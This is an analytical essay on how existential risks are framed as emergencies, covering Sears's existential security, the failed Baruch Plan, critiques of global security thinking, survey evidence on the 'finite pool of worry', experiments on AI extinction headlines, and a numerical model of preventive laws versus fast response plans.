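Wæver and Buzan originally expected most securitisation to happen between states, nations and similar groups, which readily see one another as threats. It is harder to find an audience for claims about the whole of humanity. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) reconsidered how much securitisation happens above the level of the state, and argued that some securitisations work on a larger scale and organise smaller ones beneath them. During the Cold War, for example, a government could present a local rebellion as one front in a worldwide struggle and expect its allies to treat it that way.

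Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, lists their four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. The Cold War and the war on terror set people against other people, while the anti-nuclear and climate campaigns mainly concern a physical danger to humanity or the planet, as warnings of an engineered pandemic would.

An emergency claim made on behalf of humanity has less legal backing than one made on behalf of a nation. Vuori points out that most states have legislation for national emergencies, while an international declaration of a climate emergency recognises the danger but does not automatically give any official new powers. Such claims can also challenge the states that would have to act on them, since anti-nuclear campaigners have sometimes presented the surrender of sovereignty as the solution. Even a superpower can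 fail to get its framing accepted abroad. The Cold War frame took hold in Indonesia because people there could fit communism into existing ideas about "bad elements", but the American war on terror did not work in the same way.

In *Existential Security*, the political scientist Nathan Sears (2020) proposed that security policy should centre on the survival of humankind. He was concerned with human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilisation or human extinction, and he thought that treating them as matters of national security could make them worse.

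In his doctoral dissertation, Sears examines why states keep failing to do what he proposed. According to its abstract, which appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world body has the authority to speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. They may agree on extraordinary measures if their leaders see a danger that all peoples share, but if the leaders see a rival who may gain from that danger, each power puts its own power and security ahead of human survival.

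Sears thought that three things determine which view wins: the stability of the balance of power, the influence of the domestic groups promoting each view, and the beliefs of leaders. He applied this to attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014.

In Sears's account, an emergency frame about the nation replaces the one about humanity, which is a different route to displacement from the ones critics usually describe. A campaigner who persuades a government that a technology could kill everyone also tells its generals how powerful the technology is, and they may conclude that they need it before anyone else gets it.

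### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to control atomic energy is a good test of Sears's argument because few dangers have been demonstrated so vividly. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a coming arms race. After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, scientists organised to demand international control. Stalin agreed in December to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

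In March an American committee under Dean Acheson, of the State Department, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, designed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would itself run the most dangerous activities, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee wanted the authority to do leading research, because a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. Enforcement would rely on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. In Corry's terms, this was a plan for governing a risk, because it dealt with the conditions that made atomic war possible.

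Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN commission, changed the plan before presenting it. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and he framed it as a response to an emergency. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" and had to choose "World Peace or World Destruction".

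The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, the United States offered to give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one. A few days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse, a ban under which states would first destroy their existing bombs, which only the United States had. On 1 July the American military exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of December, but the Soviet Union opposed it in the Security Council and it went no further. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, Stalin would not accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a deal that might preserve the American lead, even briefly.

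The case fits Sears's theory fairly well. Both governments discussed saving humanity, and both judged the terms by what would happen if the other side cheated. Baruch's sequence would have required the Soviet Union to forgo the bomb while the United States still had it, and Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

A simpler explanation is that the plan would have failed however anyone framed it. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two powers had conflicting global interests, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Some supporters of the idea were tentative or cynical from the start.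 On this view, the national frame may have been a symptom of the rivalry rather than a cause.

Sears can reply that the balance of power is one of his own variables. But including it makes it harder to say what the frame adds, because a theory that accounts for the rivalry would predict failure in 1946 whatever Baruch had said. A clearer test would compare two equally bitter rivalries in which leaders saw the danger differently. Zaidi and Dafoe also caution that the period is in a sense a single observation, that one large shock might have changed the outcome, and that historians have written much less about the Soviet side than about the American.

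Lewis-Jones (2025) offers another explanation in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, arguing that states draw "ontological security", roughly a stable sense of who they are, from the routines of having and managing nuclear weapons. This may help explain why states kept their arsenals for decades. It is less useful for explaining 1946, when the United States had been a nuclear power for under a year and the Soviet Union was not yet one.

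This history does not follow the sequence that critics usually describe. The alarm of 1945 produced a detailed design for a permanent institution within eight months, and no stopgap defeated it. The national frame also did not rule out standing rules permanently. The U.S. Congress study *The Baruch Plan*, issued after the Moscow summit of May 1972, notes that the agreements signed there had limited the numbers of offensive and defensive nuclear systems, at least for a time. Two rivals could agree on limits when each thought them good for its own security, but this took 26 years and left both with enough weapons to destroy each other.

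### Whose security?

Sears assumed that humanity is something a policy can protect. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, reply that somebody has to define humanity first, and that defining it is a use of power. People who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation have often excluded others, classing them with nature as "savages". The phrase "the survival of humanity" also hides the fact that some populations today do far more than others to produce extreme risks, and some are far more exposed to them. Hobson and Corry fear that, in practice, a global security elite would run existential security and pursue the interests of the strongest states in everyone's name.

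The Baruch Plan, which they do not discuss, illustrates the worry. An American, speaking for the world, proposed terms under which America would be the last to disarm. Whether or not Baruch was sincere, the Soviet government had an obvious reason to suspect that his proposal served American interests.

Hobson and Corry also doubt that security thinking stays the same when it moves from the state to the planet. Sears had written that the logic of protecting something from threats to its survival is the same whatever is being protected. But Wæver based his account of that logic on the national security institutions that states built from around 1940, which assume a sovereign who decides when the rules no longer apply. Declaring planetary security a goal might therefore introduce the powers of a world state without anyone having argued for one.

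These warnings are untested, since no government has adopted existential security as a policy. The doubt about security habits also gives Sears some support. If people can hardly think about security except in national terms, that would help to explain why appeals to humanity so often turn into contests between states. International bodies can also have narrow powers. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, check nuclear material in many countries without governing them. Hobson and Corry's objection applies much more strongly to proposals that would give a global body power over what everyone does.

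### Prevention by exceptional means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered such powers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with little capacity to prevent crime or govern globally, and people with every sort of motive.

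Suppose that a billion people could make a deadly virus at home, and that one in a million of them wanted to. The police would have to stop a thousand people, and missing one might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Licensing laboratories would not help much, because people would not need one. Bostrom discusses possible remedies, including surveillance of everybody, with officers ready to step in at once, and much stronger global governance. He regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and does not recommend building such a system now. Hobson and Corry nevertheless call it the most dramatic indication so far of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead.

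Universal surveillance would be risk politics by Corry's test, because it would address the conditions that make harm possible, act before anyone had released a virus, and last indefinitely. It would also be more intrusive than nearly any emergency measure a democracy has taken. Emergency and prevention are therefore not simple opposites, because how long a measure lasts is separate from how far it exceeds the ordinary limits on power. A quarantine under a public health statute may be brief and lawful, while a permanent surveillance system may be subject to no effective limit. Anyone who judges preventive measures only by their strength and durability would count the surveillance system as a success.

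Extreme prevention can seem justified without any near deadline if the stakes are large enough. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, trace this to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they consider the most influential in the study of existential risk. It combines the hope that humans will develop into better, posthuman beings, the view that morality requires as much total well-being as possible, and the view that effects on the distant future often matter most. They cite an estimate of 10¹⁶ future people even if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a billion has an expected value of

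10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁷

or ten million lives. Almost any cost to people now alive looks small beside that. In the formula that Lenton and colleagues proposed, the damage D becomes so large that the score for emergency stays high even when the catastrophe is centuries away.

Cremer and Kemp think that these assumptions may be particularly vulnerable to securitisation and misuse, and that few people share them. In one survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes this kind of utilitarianism. They want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction, and they want democratic deliberation about which measures to take.

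Their criticism does not remove the case for prevention, but it changes the estimated benefit. If a virus could kill four billion people now alive, reducing the chance of that happening by one in a million would save 4,000 lives in expectation. That benefit justifies a good deal of laboratory inspection, and a treasury can weigh it against other ways to save 4,000 lives, but it doesn't automatically outweigh everyone's privacy. Deliberation would not guarantee a mild policy, since a frightened public might vote for the surveillance.

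### The narrowness of hazards

Bostrom's urn directs attention to the dangerous invention. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argue that this kind of focus narrows the choice of policies too early. They break existential risk into three factors:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, which in a pandemic is the virus. A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems, such as overstretched hospitals or distrust of health officials, that makes people more likely to succumb. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach those weaknesses, for instance through crowded housing and air travel. Researchers who look for single events that could kill everyone tend to recommend ways of stopping those events, and can miss slower routes to extinction in which several lesser problems combine.

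Liu and colleagues also see a political danger in the simple fix. A government that has paid for faster vaccine production can cite it as proof of action, and may then put off more complicated or expensive changes. This resembles the displacement that critics blame on emergency talk, but it could also happen without urgency, such as when a campaigner calmly describes one virus and one remedy.

Halving any of the formula's three factors halves the product, so the formula alone gives no reason to prefer work on vulnerability. The better argument for it is that many hazards exploit the same weaknesses. Even if a government prevents every engineered virus, natural influenza can still overwhelm its hospitals, whereas spare beds help against both. But no number of beds would let most people in the target cities survive a full nuclear war, so in that case work on the hazard has to come first. Liu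 and colleagues accept that direct technical solutions may be indispensable for some risks.

They add that a measure against one hazard can create another. AI-enhanced surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but a totalitarian government could use the same system to decide whom to arrest.

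## Competition for attention and concern

The concern and resource versions of the displacement claim both assume that alarm about a new issue uses up something limited, which could be a person's capacity for worry, space in public debate, or a government's capacity to handle several issues at once.

If people can worry about only so much, a voter frightened by a campaign about catastrophic technology risk will worry less about floods and may stop asking for flood defences. Space in public debate is more obviously limited, because a newspaper has one front page and readers share only so many articles. Floods could disappear from the news while voters worried about them as much as ever. In that case, flood defences would suffer only if politicians set their priorities by news coverage.

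The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described the limit on governments' attention in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) and in later work. Most issues are usually left to specialists, such as the officials, legislators and lobbyists who deal with flood insurance or reactor safety. Many groups of specialists can work in parallel, but the president and Congress as a whole have to take up issues more or less one at a time. Policy usually changes little while only specialists are handling an issue, and large changes tend to come when the president and Congress take it up.

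On this account, the regulator's lawyers could keep drafting the licensing law while ministers dealt with an unrelated emergency. The law would be late only if it needed a vote, a signature or new money during the emergency. An alarm about the same technology might even lead ministers to take up the law sooner than its drafters had expected. Competition for leaders' attention therefore mainly threatens standing work that is waiting for a decision from above, and does less harm to work that already has staff and a budget.

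### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when another worry grows, concern about the environment shrinks. Early support came from the 2008 recession, when people became more doubtful that climate change was real or severe.

Covid-19 was a much harsher test because it was a real emergency that killed people and closed schools. If even Covid did not reduce worry about other dangers, a campaigner's speech probably would not either.

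*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents, in April 2019 and June 2020, the second after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, answers did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. Asked whether Covid or climate change was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, they split 43 percent to 42. For the world, they chose climate change by 55 percent to 33.

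The survey has no comparison group unaffected by the pandemic. The 14 months between the two rounds also included school strikes, Australian wildfires and a British law committing the country to net zero emissions. These events might have increased worry about climate change, and the pandemic might have offset the increase. Evensen and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt it. Only 3 percent of respondents said that they or a family member had taken part in the strikes, whereas Covid had affected nearly everyone. People who had heard about the strikes or the fires had not changed their view of the danger more than other respondents had.

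Weber helped run a larger test, reported in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023), which measured attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. The team concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

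*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a poster presenting an early version of the work, drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People whose worry about Covid grew tended to become more worried about climate change as well. When Covid took up more of the news, climate change and terrorism got less coverage, but the economy and unemployment got more. An alarm can apparently increase attention to related subjects, which would help the licensing law if the alarm is about the technology the law covers.

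Other studies disagree about the direction of the effect. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) cites research showing a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. It also reports a telephone survey of 2,014 adults in Ukraine, conducted in September and October 2023. Among those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56 percent were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44 percent of those whom the war had affected least. After adjusting for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the first group. A fixed pool of worry would predict the opposite pattern, although there was no survey from before the invasion to compare with, and people who are anxious by temperament may give high answers to both questions.

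The best recent evidence for the hypothesis comes from China. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that residents of Nanjing considered air pollution less dangerous in 2022 than in 2018 and 2019. The air had become cleaner and people had more trust in the government's ability to control pollution, but neither change explained the fall in perceived danger. However, the researchers interviewed the first group face to face and surveyed a different group online in 2022, and they caution against treating the difference as a strict causal effect.

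The World Risk Poll, an international survey that asks people to name the greatest danger in their daily lives, is also cited as evidence for a limited pool of worry. Between 2019 and 2021, the share naming health rose from 14.67 to 19.57 percent, while the share naming pollution fell from 0.62 to 0.38 percent. This evidence is weak because, if respondents can give only one answer, anyone who switches to health has to drop another danger, even if they worry about it as much as before.

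### The space in public debate

Attention is much easier to displace. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate change material fell by 80 percent as Covid spread in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again. In Britain, Evensen and colleagues found that the word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of tweets with a known location in the year before March 2020, and in 0.064 percent over the following six months.

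The British tweets and survey cover the same months, in which public discussion of climate change more than halved while the public's view of the danger hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at Twitter might have concluded that people had stopped caring, as Smirnov and Hsieh nearly did. Their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022), reports that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger as Covid cases and deaths rose, and presents this as support for the finite pool of worry. But the result could also mean that the angriest people had switched to tweeting about Covid, leaving calmer people to write the remaining tweets about climate change.

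People might also come to worry less about a danger that stays out of the news for years. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes experiments in which directing people's attention to an environmental danger was enough to make it seem more serious, and a lack of attention could have the opposite effect. The pandemic surveys covered only months, so they would have missed such a slow decline in worry.

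### Extinction headlines and present harms

The dispute over artificial intelligence raises a narrower version of the same question. In 2023, leading researchers and company executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Critics replied that these warnings distracted people from harm AI was already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called the warnings a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention, and an editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument.

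Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. They preregistered their hypotheses. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

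The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

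Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked about "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a given outcome or be capable of causing it. They decided that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. The adjusted P values allow for the number of hypotheses tested, because the three studies had 69 in total and some would otherwise look significant by chance.

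| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks: capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
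| Immediate risks: capability | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines thought AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Most of their ratings of immediate harms also rose slightly, though only the rise in Study 1 remained significant after adjustment. These ratings should have fallen if people had a fixed amount of worry about AI. Participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

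The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, where participants who had read about human extinction thought that harms such as bias and misinformation would matter less if they happened. The effect is plausible because almost any harm seems minor compared with extinction, but after adjustment the result narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it. Its estimate was slightly positive, and the reported P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. Half the participants in Study 2 were British and none in Study 3 were, so the effect might still exist in Britain, but it seems more likely that the Study 2 result was due to chance.

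This is good evidence against the view that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence against other versions of the distraction argument. Participants read a few headlines once and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas the critics were worried about months of coverage. The control group read nothing, so the existential headlines did not replace other coverage. In a real newspaper, a story about extinction may run instead of one about a biased hiring system, and readers who never see the second story can't be worried by it.

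The experiments also did not compare emergency action with prevention. A headline about existential risk does not necessarily frame the risk as an emergency. Someone who worries equally about extinction and bias could support a licensing law, a six-month ban or neither.

### Calling it an emergency

Feldman and Hart (2021), in *Upping the ante*, tested the word "emergency" itself by showing participants news stories on Twitter that referred to "climate change", "climate crisis" or "climate emergency". The wording had no effect on engagement. According to Axios' *What moves the climate communications needle*, engagement meant fear, hope, belief that people can solve the problem together, support for policies and intended political action. But "climate emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible and newsworthy than "climate change" did.

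The content of the stories mattered more than the label. Stories about the effects of climate change, such as wildfires, produced more fear and less hope than stories about action, such as state climate plans. A campaigner who says "emergency" may therefore gain little and become slightly less trusted. By 2021, however, readers had probably seen the phrase "climate emergency" many times, so seeing it again may have given them no new information. Calling a less familiar danger an emergency could have a larger effect. Feldman and Hart also did not measure the effect of repeated exposure, which they thought might build support or lead some people to disengage.

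Stronger crisis framing seems to have mixed effects. Center for Media at Risk's *How Climate News Framing Impacts Readers* summarises research led by Alyssa Sinclair, who worked with journalists to rewrite real climate headlines and opening sentences. One version said that climate change threatened to destroy an Alaskan village, and another said that the villagers were adapting. Both framings made people more willing to read and share the articles. The crisis versions raised more money when participants could donate, but participants remembered their content less well. Unlike an immediate donation, commenting on a draft regulation a year later depends on remembering the issue, so crisis framing might be worse at producing the kind of support that a licensing law needs, though the experiment did not follow participants for long enough to tell.

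Some framing experiments have found competition between issues. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe one by Genschel and colleagues, in which Europeans supported climate policy less after reading a message that mentioned Covid or Russian military aggression than after reading one about climate change alone. But another experiment found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. Support for a policy may be easier to shift than worry about the danger, because a policy costs money and people may think another crisis needs the money more.

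Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The messages covered six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Respondents saw the messages in sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Jobs and children scored highest and existential risk lowest. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on such issues, and they wanted to know which message would mobilise people.

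The method can show that people prefer other messages to one on existential risk, but not that the existential risk message has no effect, since any ranking puts one message last. Respondents also only chose between messages and did not write to their representatives. Still, the result makes one form of the distraction argument less plausible. If people find extinction the least compelling thing they hear about AI, it is unlikely to be displacing their concern about jobs and children.

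### Did the warnings take anything from present harms?

Records from after the warnings of 2023 give some indication of what happened to money and public interest, which survey experiments cannot show. The Ford Foundation is a major funder of organisations that work on AI's present harms. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $0.57 million over five years. In August 2023, three months after the best-known extinction warning, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

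Google searches show a similar pattern. Interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" was higher after the extinction warnings than before them, and well-known critics of the industry gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about extinction risk were associated with slightly fewer searches about AI and copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no clear relationship.

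This evidence does not rule out that the warnings drew attention and money away from present harms. ChatGPT increased interest in AI at the same time, so funding and searches related to present harms might have grown even faster without the talk of extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 funding may have been decided before the warnings. Official attention was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks, but at the British government's AI safety summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks concerned extinction or related dangers. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to the present harms.

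There is a general reason to expect concern about one risk from a technology to increase concern about its other risks. Someone who learns that AI companies cannot fully control their systems has a reason to fear both biased decisions and catastrophes. The remedies overlap too, since an inspector with access to a company's systems can test for both. The small increases in concern about immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments fit this argument. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument himself, has since said that he was wrong. He thinks campaigners on catastrophe and campaigners on present harms have often helped each other, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

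The argument is weaker when the remedies compete. A legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose what the bill covers, and a company that pays for tests of catastrophic risk may cut its work on bias. Present harms could also distract from catastrophic ones if legislators pass a law on deepfakes and consider AI dealt with, but Hoes and Gilardi did not test for this.

The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to the *Nature* editorial in *Big bang, low bar*. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Since leading scientists in the field had warned of catastrophe, he thinks *Nature* needed much better evidence before dismissing their warnings. He accepts that time and money are finite, and concludes that the same people should consider near and distant risks together, to avoid inefficient specialisation.

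Critics could accept Price's principle about which risks deserve attention and still say that the warnings have drawn too much of it. But much of the argument about distraction is about the size of the risks. People who consider extinction a serious possibility would want some attention to move towards it, while people who consider it science fiction object to diverting any.

### From opinion to official agendas

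Public concern can influence governments. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study of how people saw a coronavirus pandemic and climate change, found that people who considered either danger more threatening were also more supportive of government spending on research to reduce it. But governments may not act on that support. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public gives an issue low priority, as it does with AI, officials and organised interests largely determine the policy. This is probably true of the licensing law. Most voters have never heard of it, so their steady concern about the technology would not necessarily protect it.

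Psychologists have studied how individuals choose between tasks, which may be closer to what happens inside a ministry. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, 2018) reports five experiments by Zhu, Yang Yang and Christopher Hsee in which participants chose between a task with a short deadline and a more rewarding task without one. The experiments ruled out common good reasons for doing the urgent task first, such as that it is easier, pays sooner, or can be finished before starting the important one. Government Executive (2018) describes one task, copying out a series of captchas backwards, which participants could do only once and which led to no further paid work. A short deadline still made people more likely to choose the less rewarding task. Portland Press Herald reports that this mere urgency effect was stronger among people who felt busier.

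Overloaded lawmakers, like those in Nathan and Hyams' study, might well behave the same way. But a government, unlike a single participant, can assign the two tasks to different people, and a legislature can reserve time for a bill months ahead. The experiments made the urgent task less valuable by design, so choosing it was a mistake. If an emergency claim is true, a minister who sets all other work aside to deal with the danger may be right. The experiments are better evidence that deadlines can pull officials towards trivial work, such as answering today's press questions, than that emergency claims pull them away from prevention.

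The pandemic shows that official agendas can change substantially while public opinion stays about the same. In the spring of 2020, the United Nations and the British government postponed the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow from November 2020 to November 2021. A few weeks later, respondents to Evensen and colleagues' survey were about as worried about climate change as they had been a year earlier, so a survey of public concern would not have revealed the postponement. The conference was delayed because delegates could not safely travel, which had little to do with how worried people were about climate change. The delay may not have set climate policy back a full year, because officials could keep working between conferences.

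Researchers would have to count what governments do to find out whether an alarm displaces standing work. Baumgartner and Jones set up a database that sorts several decades of American congressional hearings, laws and other government activity by topic, and others have built similar databases for other countries. A researcher could use these to check whether hearings on reactor safety or laboratory inspection became rarer after an alarm about something else. The number of hearings would matter as well as the share, because a burst of emergency hearings lowers every other topic's share even if no committee cancels anything. The count would still miss much of the standing work, including the hours that a regulator's lawyers spend on a draft before legislators see it.

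## How short deadlines favour fast measures over slow ones

A minister who gives full attention to the technology the campaigner warns about still has to choose between finishing the licensing law and preparing something faster, such as a response plan. The better choice depends on how soon the catastrophe might come.

### An illustration in numbers

A small model with invented numbers can show how much the date matters. A single catastrophe arrives at a constant yearly rate h, so the average wait is 1/h years. The licensing law takes effect after 6 years and then prevents the catastrophe with probability 0.6. The response plan, which might consist of stockpiles and trained crews, is ready after 1 year and reduces the damage by 0.3, or 30 percent. Neither measure helps if the catastrophe comes before it is ready. The chance that the catastrophe holds off for at least t years is exp(−ht),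 so the expected share of the damage that each measure averts is:

law = 0.6 × exp(−6h)

plan = 0.3 × exp(−h)

At a rate of 5 percent a year, the law averts 44 percent of the damage and the plan averts 29 percent. At 33 percent a year, the law averts 8 percent and the plan 22 percent. The two avert equal damage when exp(5h) = 2, where h is the annual rate. This gives a rate of about 13.9 percent, or an average wait of about seven years.

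| Yearly rate | Average wait | Law only | Plan only | Both in full | One budget, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 13.9% | 7 years | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 33% | 3 years | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

If the average wait really is three years, a minister who can take only one measure should choose the plan. The warning then weakens preventive governance, which is displacement, but nobody has made a mistake. If the rate is 5 percent but the minister believes it is 33, choosing the plan averts 0.285 of the damage, when the law would have averted 0.444. The opposite error, choosing the law when the rate is 33 percent, averts 0.083 instead of 0.216. With these numbers, exaggeration reduces the share of damage averted by about 0.16 and complacency reduces it by about 0.13, so neither is clearly the safer error.

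A government that can pay for both measures in full does better with both at any of these rates. The plan covers the years before the law takes effect, and afterwards reduces the damage in cases the law fails to prevent. The warning then does not displace either measure, and may lead the government to adopt a plan alongside a law already under way.

Splitting a fixed budget between the law and the plan helps only if the first half of the spending on each achieves more than the second half would. The last column of the table shows the results of a split if half the money buys 70 percent of each measure's effect. The split does about as well as the law alone at a rate of 5 percent and nearly as well as the plan alone at 33 percent, so it is useful when nobody knows the rate. If the two rates are equally likely, the law averts 0.26 on average, the plan 0.25 and the split 0.32. But if half the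 money bought only half the effect, the split would average 0.24, and the minister would do better to pick one measure.

A single best guess about the date can also mislead. At 19 percent, the average of 5 and 33 percent, the plan beats the law by 0.25 to 0.19. Weighing the two possibilities separately puts the law slightly ahead, because the law does most of its good if the catastrophe is slow to arrive, and the average leaves out that possibility.

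Among other simplifications, the model holds the yearly rate constant, though the rate could rise if a technology becomes more dangerous as it improves. The model also fixes the law's delay at six years and its effect at 0.6, but a deadline might speed up the drafting, and a hurried law might work less well.

### Planning for a date nobody knows

The model also assumes that the drafters already know what the law should say. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) points out that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends a decade making one kind of AI safer may later find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of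 the expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work are worth more the earlier they happen. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by correcting course sooner. Training and better organisation bring benefits for more years if they start early. Recruiting people who recruit others can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord suggests that an early hour of it could produce a hundred hours of later work. Some tasks also have what he calls serial depth, meaning each stage must finish before the next begins, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. He was least certain about this factor, since the business examples he knew of had lead times of a couple of years at most. Rulemaking may be a better example, because OSHA could not hold hearings on a text it had not yet proposed, however many people it hired.

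For preventive governance, Ord's argument favours building general capacity early and settling the details when the danger is clearer. A legislature could create the regulator, pay for inspectors and give them the power to write rules, without fixing in statute which tests a firm must pass. The inspectors would still be useful if the danger turned out to be different from what was expected. A short deadline instead favours specific measures against the danger as people currently picture it. Ord does allow for some specific early research, to learn whether a risk is credible and to attract serious researchers to it.

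Ord returned to timing in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay about AI powerful enough to transform the world. Experts disagree so widely about when it will arrive that he recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates. He puts the chance that it will arrive within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. A constant rate with the same five-year chance would be about 4.5 percent a year, low enough for the law in the model to do better than the plan. For people whose best project would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it would remain their best about half the time after they allowed for the risk of finishing too late.

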